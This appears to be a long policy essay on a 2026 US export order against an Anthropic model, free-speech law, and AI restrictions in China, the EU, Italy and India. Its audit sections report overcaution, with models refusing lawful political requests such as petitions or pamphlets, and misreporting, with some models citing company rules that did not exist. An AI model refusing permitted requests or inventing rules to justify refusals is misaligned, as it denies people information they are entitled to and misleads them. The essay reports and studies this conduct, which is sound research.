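Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 the company sued the government in Washington, calling the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims that the order violated the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies. As part of the IEEPA claim, Legion argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. To win on that claim, Legion would first have to persuade a judge that IEEPA's limits apply to an order made under a different statute.

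The Administrative Procedure Act is also of limited use, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of it, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion could still argue that Commerce had gone completely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court has compared that kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. The exemption would not apply to a constitutional claim, so people who want a court to review an export order have a practical reason to call it a restriction on speech.

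The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the suit has produced no known ruling on whether a model counts as informational material. Officials could argue that this leaves the court nothing to decide. But Lutnick has not promised to refrain from sending another letter, and Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court let a man's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List continue. The government had removed him from the list while he was suing, but it had not shown that it wouldn't put him back.

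### Encryption again

EFF, the digital rights group whose lawyers represented Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s, regards the order as a repeat of the encryption controls. It argues that people need access to tools like language models to speak freely, and that export controls are especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of AI may justify limited regulation, but objects that the government restricted one company's models and not others with similar abilities.

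The parallel has an obvious weakness, because Bernstein wanted to publish his own code and Anthropic keeps its code secret. A judge could fully accept the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion and still find that Anthropic was not trying to communicate source code to anyone. The people with a speech claim were mostly customers, who wanted to read the models' answers or use them in their own writing.

EFF's comparison works better for the licence itself. The encryption rules gave officials wide discretion, with no firm deadline and no judge to check their decisions, which is why the Ninth Circuit panel had objected to them. The June letter had the same flaws, and it did not give Anthropic the specific details of the government's concern. If using a chatbot is covered speech, a licence without standards would be hard to defend under *City of Lakewood*, the case about permits for newspaper boxes, however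 good the government's reasons.

Customers' First Amendment rights depend on where they are. Foreigners abroad have none, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2020 case about foreign charities. The German student in Boston has them, and would have made a better plaintiff for a test case than a software company. Americans have the strongest rights, but Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut them off. The government would say Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from its foreign customers.

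An American who lost Fable 5 could respond by citing *Reno v. ACLU*. Congress had made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law, partly because most websites had no affordable way to check ages and would have had to withhold lawful material from adults too. The American could make the same argument about checking nationality. The comparison isn't exact, since the law in *Reno* was plainly about content, but the government allowed 90 minutes for compliance, so it can hardly say that it didn't foresee the shutdown.

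Better identity checks would remove this problem but create another, because the next order might let Americans use a model only after showing a passport. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality. Corliss Lamont won his case because he had to return a postcard before he could read the *Peking Review*. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court let Texas require proof of age on pornographic websites, so a demand for identification is not automatically unconstitutional. Such a demand would be harder to justify for a general chatbot, which people also ask about politics and their health.

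SpeechMap makes the broadest speech argument. It compares the episode to the licensing of printing presses, which let the Crown control publishing while everyone remained free to talk in the town square. More and more people write with AI models, so a model that won't help with a subject makes it harder to write about. SpeechMap calls this "algorithmic prior restraint" because the restriction takes effect before there is any text to remove.

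Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout, so someone writing to a senator would barely have noticed the difference. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Arcara* when it observed that the bookshop could move to another address. The loss was more serious for people whose work needs the best model. More than a hundred security executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls because their teams used such models to find and repair software flaws. Their argument against the order is strong as a matter of policy, but it is mostly about fixing software rather than speech.

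### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

Even a court that accepted the speech argument might uphold an order like this one. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a 2024 law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. If ByteDance didn't sell in time, American companies could no longer host the app or offer it for download. TikTok and some of its roughly 170 million American users sued.

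The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found the law content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, because China could use the app to collect a great deal of personal information about Americans. The government had also argued that China might secretly change which videos people saw. The Court did not rely on that concern, which is about content. It thought Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

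Proving that AI is an information tool probably won't be enough to win. The government won the case over an app on which 170 million people post and watch videos, even though that app is clearly a tool of expression.

Still, the June order would have been harder to defend than the TikTok law. Congress had debated the danger of TikTok and written a statute, whereas Lutnick sent a private letter. ByteDance had nine months and could have kept the app running by selling it, while Anthropic had an hour and a half. The justices called their TikTok ruling narrow and stressed that a foreign adversary could control the app. Anthropic is an American company, and the government feared that foreigners would use its product.

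Under intermediate scrutiny the government would also have to explain why it needed such a broad order. Anthropic dealt with the reported flaw by training a classifier, which took less than three weeks and did not require shutting out every foreigner. The government would answer that on June 12 nobody knew the repair would work. A judge would probably accept that as a reason for the first few days of the order, but less readily as the weeks went by.

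Judges tend to defer to the government when it says a threat to national security is urgent. In the TikTok case, the urgency faded quickly. The Biden administration's lawyers told the Court the danger was grave, but Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing the law while he arranged a sale.

### Was the order aimed at Anthropic?

Rozenshtein mentions some evidence that the order was retaliation. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was still in court, welcomed the order and said it showed he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon.

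Other evidence points the other way. Hegseth did not sign the letter, and the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own partners. Later that month, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but it had apparently refused a request first.

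On the day of the letter, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power, with protections against political favouritism, in an essay a few days earlier. Anthropic objected that this order met none of those conditions and that the standard behind it would stop nearly every new model from any developer. The company did not sue over the order or claim a right to offer whatever model it liked.

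Anthropic, the company most affected by the order, therefore rejects a large part of the information-tool argument, so it is unlikely to make that argument in court. The argument may still be right, since customers have rights of their own and a large developer may find licensing easier to comply with than a small one would.

### Testing before release

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release so officials can look for dangers, mainly in cybersecurity. The executive order expressly says it creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer nevertheless puts "voluntary" in quotation marks, because a company that declines a review now knows that Commerce can restrict its model within hours.

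Cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions either. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch but still received the letter. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials and agreed to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

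Some of Anthropic's commitments seem more voluntary than others. It had been letting officials test its models for nearly two years, so it would probably have offered early access anyway. The new classifier looks more like a concession. Anthropic thought the reported behaviour was routine defensive work but blocked it anyway, accepting more false alarms for its customers. The company may also have had commercial reasons to please the government, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

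SpeechMap argues that the cybersecurity filter is now effectively regulation, because Anthropic could not safely loosen it. That is probably right for as long as officials care about the filter. SpeechMap also raises concerns about Fable 5's biology and chemistry filters. The government may have asked for nothing there, or it may have asked for something the filters already did, and outsiders cannot tell which.

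A user who wanted to challenge a refusal would need to show that the government caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social media companies had removed blamed pressure from the Biden administration. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. A user whose biology question Fable 5 refused would have the same difficulty, but one whose coding request it refused might do better, because Lutnick publicly said that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

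Even then, the rule in *Vullo* against pressure through private companies applies to officials who set out to punish or suppress speech, and SpeechMap says nobody was targeting speech. SpeechMap proposes that the government publish what it asks of developers, under what authority and by what standard. This is sensible whether or not filters are censorship. A summary could leave out the details of a flaw and still tell users who decided what their chatbot may discuss. In SpeechMap's tests, Fable 5's responses changed for only a small fraction of prompts after its return, so the immediate effect on what people could ask was slight.

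### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against models entering systems they were not meant to. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by a board.

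According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Because the accord is only morally binding, Meta would face no fine under it for never submitting to an independent audit, and the accord alone would give officials little basis for taking the company to court. But Commerce could still send Meta a letter about its next model, citing some other reason, and Meta's lawyers would remember what happened to Fable 5. So the accord can fairly be called too weak by people who want strict safety rules and too strong by people who fear informal government power. A statute with penalties, published standards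 and a right of appeal would partly answer both objections.

The accord raises less of a free speech problem than the negotiations over Fable 5's filters did, because auditors can check whether a company can contain its models without judging the models' answers. That would change if the audits also covered what models may say to the public.

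## AI restrictions and access to information outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

In China, officials must approve a model's answers before the public can use the model. China therefore offers the most evidence on how AI controls affect what people can find out. European and Indian officials have also restricted access to models, but more briefly and with less political control over the answers.

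### China's rules for public chatbots

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also forbids obscenity, ethnic hatred and "fake and harmful information".

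A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the Measures this is a filing rather than a licence, but companies must complete it before launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the regulator registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

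The Measures don't limit the size of a training run, and they exempt universities and companies that develop models without offering them to the public. Anyone who offers a model to the public must explain its training data to inspectors. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, report it and correct the model, for instance by retraining it.

Chinese users who want a chatbot with a different policy can't easily switch to a foreign one. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and China had begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Their situation differs from that of users in an American case, where a judge let Baidu leave democracy activists out of its search results and pointed out that users could switch to another search engine.

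The final Measures were milder than the April 2023 draft, which would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate. After researchers objected publicly and Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, the regulator required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may also have decided that chatbots are less threatening than social media, since a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a forbidden post can reach millions.

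### How a company tests its refusals

A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 explains how to comply. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, including subversion, separatism, age discrimination and stolen trade secrets. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it.

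A company first writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers then give the model a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the risks.

The company also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each to test refusals, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. Both thresholds appear in an appendix of reference methods, so a company may have some room to depart from them.

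Because of the limit on refusing permitted questions, a company can't comply by building a chatbot that won't discuss China. The chatbot has to discuss the country's history in an acceptable way. It can therefore withhold information without refusing to answer, which makes censorship harder to measure.

Under the standard, companies should also not collect data from any source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". If a website often criticised the Party, companies might have to exclude all of it from their training data, even pages unrelated to politics, such as recipes and football reports.

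In September 2026 the regulator announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, so the total is a poor measure of political censorship. The regulator also said that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had tightened their review of training data and answers.

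### Two audits of Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had deleted from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They normally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

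When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often, at rates of 8 to 22 per cent compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao.

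A false answer may do more damage than a refusal, because a student who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further. But models also produce false answers for ordinary technical reasons, so an error is not necessarily evidence of censorship.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter design, with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the requests in English.

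| Where the request was set | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed the city to a Chinese one, it declined and pointed to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests that expressed dissent. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of complaint but deleted posts that might bring a crowd together.

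When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries was about 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. This was partly because the models more often evaded the request without openly refusing, which they did in 23 per cent of their Chinese answers and 2 per cent of their English ones.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used prompts on a wide range of social issues, found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China, so someone researching a banned protest will meet refusals far more often than someone using DeepSeek for homework.

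### Rules, training data and company caution

The audits alone can't show that the government's rules cause these refusals. Decades of censorship have removed a lot from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what is left may have little information about a banned protest. Companies may also refuse more than the law requires, to be safe.

Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes in three ways. First, they compared languages, since a model held back by censored Chinese text should do much better in English. Models did somewhat better in English, but the difference was far smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Second, they looked at 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so general weakness can't be the main explanation. Finally, they noted that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect,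 refused least.

The comparison of languages is weaker than it looks, because gaps in a model's Chinese training text can also affect its English answers. The point about timing is based on a single model, developed at a university. The result for less sensitive questions is more convincing.

Liu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the Chinese models refuse criticism because they mistake it for mobilisation. When asked to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models did so without refusing, and they correctly identified 95 per cent of the purely critical requests as involving no organising. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals come from regulation, training data or cautious companies.

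The table also shows that American models refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, even though Chinese regulators don't approve Claude or GPT. Whatever causes this may also explain some of the Chinese models' 62-point gap.

American models show similar caution about other authoritarian countries. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on tests by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. In the Board's own report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro explains a refusal by citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited company rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not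 exist. Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A government can apparently influence a foreign model without regulating it, by filling the internet with its own account of events.

Even so, Chinese rules are very probably a major cause of the Chinese refusals. The national standard sets a 95 per cent refusal rate for forbidden questions, and the regulator's teams audit political answers, so companies are unlikely to ignore the rules. How much the rules add to the other causes is much less certain.

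Chinese controls are easier to get around when companies publish their models' weights, as several Chinese companies do, because people abroad can retrain the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen. This bears on the American debate about open models, because people would lose this way of removing censorship if governments banned the publication of weights.

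### The human rights test

Most democracies outside the United States use a different test from the American one, found in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but never ratified. Both treaties expressly protect the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so readers in the countries they bind don't need a case like *Lamont* to establish that right.

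A government may restrict that freedom if it satisfies three conditions:

1. The restriction must be lawful. A published law must authorise it, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. It must have a legitimate aim from the treaty's list, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights. Sparing a minister embarrassment is not on the list.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. A government that can solve the problem by fixing one feature shouldn't switch off the whole service.

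European judges have also largely accepted that restricting a tool restricts expression. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a Swiss company wanted to use a satellite dish to show Soviet television at a trade fair, but the authorities refused to let it receive the signal without Moscow's consent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the company, holding that Article 10 protects the means of receiving information as well as the content.

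*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) is even closer to a dispute over a chatbot. A Turkish court wanted to block one website accused of insulting Atatürk's memory, and officials did so by blocking all of Google Sites. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his academic pages. The European Court found a violation because Turkish law didn't clearly authorise such a wide block and the Turkish court hadn't considered a narrower one. Customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreigners from Americans could have made a similar complaint in Europe.

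This makes it easier for a European to bring a case, but not necessarily to win it. American lawyers argue at length about whether model weights or output count as speech. A European court would probably spend little time on that question and focus on whether the government had good enough reasons for the restriction. Article 10 also lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, but its licensing provision does not mention chatbots. Judges still examine how states use this licensing power.

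### The European Union's AI Act

Developers do not need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but since August 2025 they have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

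Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The duties to document and test a model should pass the human rights test fairly easily. A published law imposes them, public safety is a legitimate aim, and Europeans can still use the model. (The Convention doesn't bind the Union directly, but the Union's own Charter of Fundamental Rights gives expression at least the same protection.)

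An order to withdraw a model would be much harder to justify. The Commission would have to explain why a safeguard or a limit on certain uses was not enough, and why Europeans should lose a tool that Canadians can still use. The Act gives it little guidance. The Commission may order a safeguard if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it may restrict a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and security, and to "society as a whole". The Commission would have a strong case for withdrawing a model that could help people attack hospitals' computers, but if it withdrew one for being bad for public debate, a court should find the definition too vague to support the order.

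The power is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but companies have sometimes limited access on their own initiative. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to developers based in the European Union. It had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its main worry was privacy law.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Privacy law also led to the first shutdown of a major chatbot in a democracy. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children out. A recent leak had also exposed some users' payment details. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

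The block lasted four weeks. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI published more about how it used data, let people object to their data being used for training, and asked users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

Italy had a published law and a legitimate aim, protecting other people's privacy. Its case was weak on proportionality because the authority acted immediately and without a hearing, and every Italian user lost the service over faults that OpenAI could repair within a month. The block was also easy to get around. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for bypassing censorship more after it began.

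Italy's data protection authority, which had restricted ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data, used the same power against DeepSeek in January 2025 for the same reason. It never told OpenAI or DeepSeek what their chatbots should say about politics.

### India's permission rule

India's case began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On March 1, his ministry issued an advisory in which it told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The ministry also told them not to let their models threaten the integrity of elections, which were a few weeks away.

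Founders and investors protested that the advisory would cripple small companies. Chandrasekhar said it applied only to large platforms. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models.

The original advisory would have failed the first step of the human rights test. It cited India's general internet rules, which didn't mention permission for AI models, and it didn't define "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so officials could have applied the word to any of them. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argues that such vague policies still give Indian officials wide discretion and lead companies to censor themselves. For example, after what happened to Gemini, a company may prefer that its chatbot not discuss Modi.

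### A ranking of countries and models

For the same think tank, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) scored six jurisdictions on how well their AI laws protect expression. They wrote the American and European chapters and asked outside experts to write the others. The contributors used human rights law as the benchmark and looked mainly at laws on elections, hate speech, defamation, sexual images and copyright. The United States scored 93.8 per cent, the European Union 91.3, Brazil 85.8, South Korea 70.0, India 58.5 and China 12.0.

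The scores rest on judgment, so the 2.5 points between the United States and Europe mean very little, but the gap between China and the rest is too large for differences in judgment to explain. The ranking measures laws about AI-generated content, so a country could score well while limiting who may use a model. It was published in October 2025, eight months before the American government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models and ten months before the European Commission could restrict any models.

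Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked eight models by their answers and by their companies' usage policies and openness about training. Scores ranged from 65.2 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 to 21.9 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3. Grok got a perfect score on contentious questions, but no company disclosed its training data. The French company Mistral's model scored 45.8 per cent, below all five American models. European law scored almost as well as American law, so the companies' own choices must account for much of the difference.

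### Political ideas and physical danger

A rule may stop an AI system from criticising the Communist Party, in order to suppress an idea, or from explaining how to make a nerve agent, in order to prevent physical harm. Opponents of AI controls fear that governments will gain this power for safety and then use it to suppress ideas.

None of these cases shows safety rules growing into censorship. China's Measures extended a censorship system that already covered newspapers and social media, and the national standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or hacking. According to the Carnegie Endowment, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control until about 2023, when a growing number of senior experts began to press for work on catastrophic risks. Because censorship came first, China is evidence of what a censoring government does with AI.

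India comes closer, because its ministry spoke of reliability a week after a dispute over an AI system's political answer. But India combined technical and political concerns from the beginning, rather than starting with a rule against weapons or cyberattacks and then widening it. It dropped the permission requirement within two weeks.

The European Union is the better place to look for a shift from preventing harm to controlling ideas, because its rules cover physical and cyber harm. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely of these to lead to control of ideas, because it concerns what people come to believe. An official could test whether a model tricks pensioners into sending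 money to strangers, but could also test whether it persuades voters to oppose immigration, which would involve judging political arguments.

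## Whether one restriction leads to wider control of information

According to the information-tool argument, once the public accepts a government power over AI, officials will reuse it to control information more widely. For example, the European Commission could use a rule against manipulation to judge political arguments. It has had the power to withdraw an AI model for only four months, so nobody can say yet whether it will do this. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* applies the argument to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It argues that if Colorado can make models reflect its views on equity, the next state or the next administration can make them reflect other views.

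The claim that one restriction leads to wider control of information is a slippery slope argument, which logic textbooks often list as a fallacy. Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, finds that odd, because people sensibly rely on such arguments all the time. For example, someone who can't stop after one potato chip is wise to refuse the first. The argument's strength depends on how likely the later result is and how bad it would be.

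In a 1985 article, "Slippery Slopes", the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out the structure of a slippery slope argument. Someone making this argument accepts that the decision under discussion (the "instant case") is harmless in itself, but claims it will make a later, harmful decision (the "danger case") more likely. For AI, the instant case might be a cap on computing power, and the danger case might be a rule on what chatbots may say about the President.

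Schauer distinguished the worry that one restriction will lead to others from the complaint that the reason for a rule is already too broad. His example, as Mayo recounts it, is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb because they could endanger the public. That reason would also justify banning a great deal of lawful writing. This objection is often the better one because it doesn't depend on a prediction. For example, a law that lets officials refuse a licence because a model is "misleading" is too broad on the day it passes, however later governments use it.

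Schauer also treated objections to who decides as a separate kind of argument. Someone could agree that Claude Fable 5 should have gone offline in June 2026 and still object to the Commerce Secretary making such decisions by private letter. Mayo doubts that this is a separate argument, since people usually object to giving an official more authority because they fear what he will do with it next. That seems true of most opponents of AI licensing.

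Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that different people may be deciding by the time a later restriction is proposed, in answer to the objection that the public can reject that restriction if it is bad. A voter who wants only a computing cap has no control over what the next Congress adds to it.

### How one decision makes another likelier

Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which one decision materially raises the chance of another, even if the two have little in common. His article is mainly about legislatures, voters and courts, and he says he did not look closely at executive decisions, the category that includes the June order. He identifies many ways one decision can lead to another. Five of them matter most for AI, and each would leave different evidence.

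**A later court relies on an earlier ruling.** Judges can give a narrow reason for a decision, but later judges may remember only part of it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers dialled from a telephone, partly because callers know the phone company keeps such records. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, both sides argued about whether it resembled *Smith*, but neither discussed that reason, even though it fitted the internet badly.

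A citation alone is poor evidence that one ruling led to another, because judges cite far more cases than influence them. Better evidence would be a court that could have decided either way and adopted the reason given in the earlier case. Judge Warren did something close to this when he used the troop-movements exception in *Near v. Minnesota* against *The Progressive*. *Near* had protected a newspaper, so a ruling in favor of free speech can still contain an exception that a later judge uses to restrict speech.

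**Officials reuse a statute.** This route is the easiest to document because officials usually have to name the law they rely on. Biden based his reporting rule for AI companies on the Defense Production Act, and Hegseth later threatened Anthropic with the same law. Lutnick then applied an export statute to people who only asked a model questions.

Governments stretch old powers to cover AI, but the prediction is that they will extend restrictions on AI to other information. It would be strongly supported if Commerce ordered an online encyclopedia to block foreign readers and cited the Fable 5 order as its model.

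An agency keeps the tools it gets for one restriction, which can lead to wider control even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh illustrates this with an invented vote on street cameras. In his example, 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it, but 30 per cent of the people in the last two groups would vote no because of the cost.

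- Cameras with face recognition get 70 per cent of the largest group, or 42 per cent of all voters, and lose.
- Plain cameras get those voters and 70 per cent of the people who want only plain cameras, another 14 per cent. With 56 per cent, they win.
- Once the town has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs almost nothing. All 60 per cent now support it, and it wins.

The people who wanted plain cameras helped bring about the result they liked least, and would have been better off voting against cameras altogether.

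A register of advanced chips could have a similar effect, because a government would pay for it to enforce a computing cap and could then use it for other purposes. It would add little to the government's power over the big chatbots, since officials who wanted to censor ChatGPT could already go to OpenAI. It would be more useful for censoring people who run open models on their own machines, because they would otherwise be hard to identify.

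A new programme would be evidence for this route if it used the old one's records or staff and would have been too expensive without them. Volokh adds that an agency's employees benefit from its growth. Maryland's film board lasted sixteen years after it lost in the Supreme Court, which shows that such bodies can be hard to abolish but not that they expand.

**Further restrictions become politically easier to pass.** Small changes attract little attention, and a movement that has just won looks stronger to legislators. Volokh also describes people who dislike a law but dislike seeing it ignored even more. If Congress banned publishing the weights of the largest models and people kept sharing copies, some who had doubted the ban might support blocking the websites that host the files. This may be the most plausible path from a safety rule to ordinary censorship, because nobody has to want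 censorship at the start.

A researcher could show that one ban had led to wider restrictions by comparing how the same legislators voted before and after it. Statements of intent are weaker evidence because they don't show whether the plan worked. For example, a California mayor who supported banning some rifles said on television that gun control had to go "one step at a time".

**Public attitudes change.** People who have no time to study a subject often assume that there is a good reason for an existing law. Volokh expects this to happen most with complicated subjects on which people have no firm views, provided they trust the institution that made the law. AI is a complicated subject. People may also credit a law with results it didn't cause. If Congress capped training runs and no catastrophe followed for five years, supporters would say the cap had worked, and it would be very hard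 to prove them wrong.

Researchers could test whether a restriction changes attitudes by asking the same survey questions before and after it, in places with and without it. If support for controlling chatbots rose equally in both, the restriction probably wasn't the cause.

In all five routes, a later restriction could follow an earlier one without being caused by it. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, discusses the fear that a law requiring Americans to buy health insurance would lead to one requiring them to buy broccoli. It argues that if both passed, the likely cause would be a shared agenda, not the insurance law. Similarly, a government that wants to control information may restrict chatbots this year and newspapers the next, even if the chatbot rule didn't make the newspaper rule any easier to impose. Supporting the prediction that one restriction will lead to another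 therefore requires evidence that the later one would have been harder to impose without the earlier one.

### Six powers compared

| Episode | Power claimed | Did it spread to other information? | Did it end? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | Approve texts before printing and limit the number of presses | It covered books and pamphlets generally from the start | Yes, in 1695 | The House of Commons declined to renew it |
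| American film boards | Approve films before anyone shows them | Not to books or newspapers | Yes; Maryland's closed in 1981 | Courts weakened the boards and legislatures ended them |
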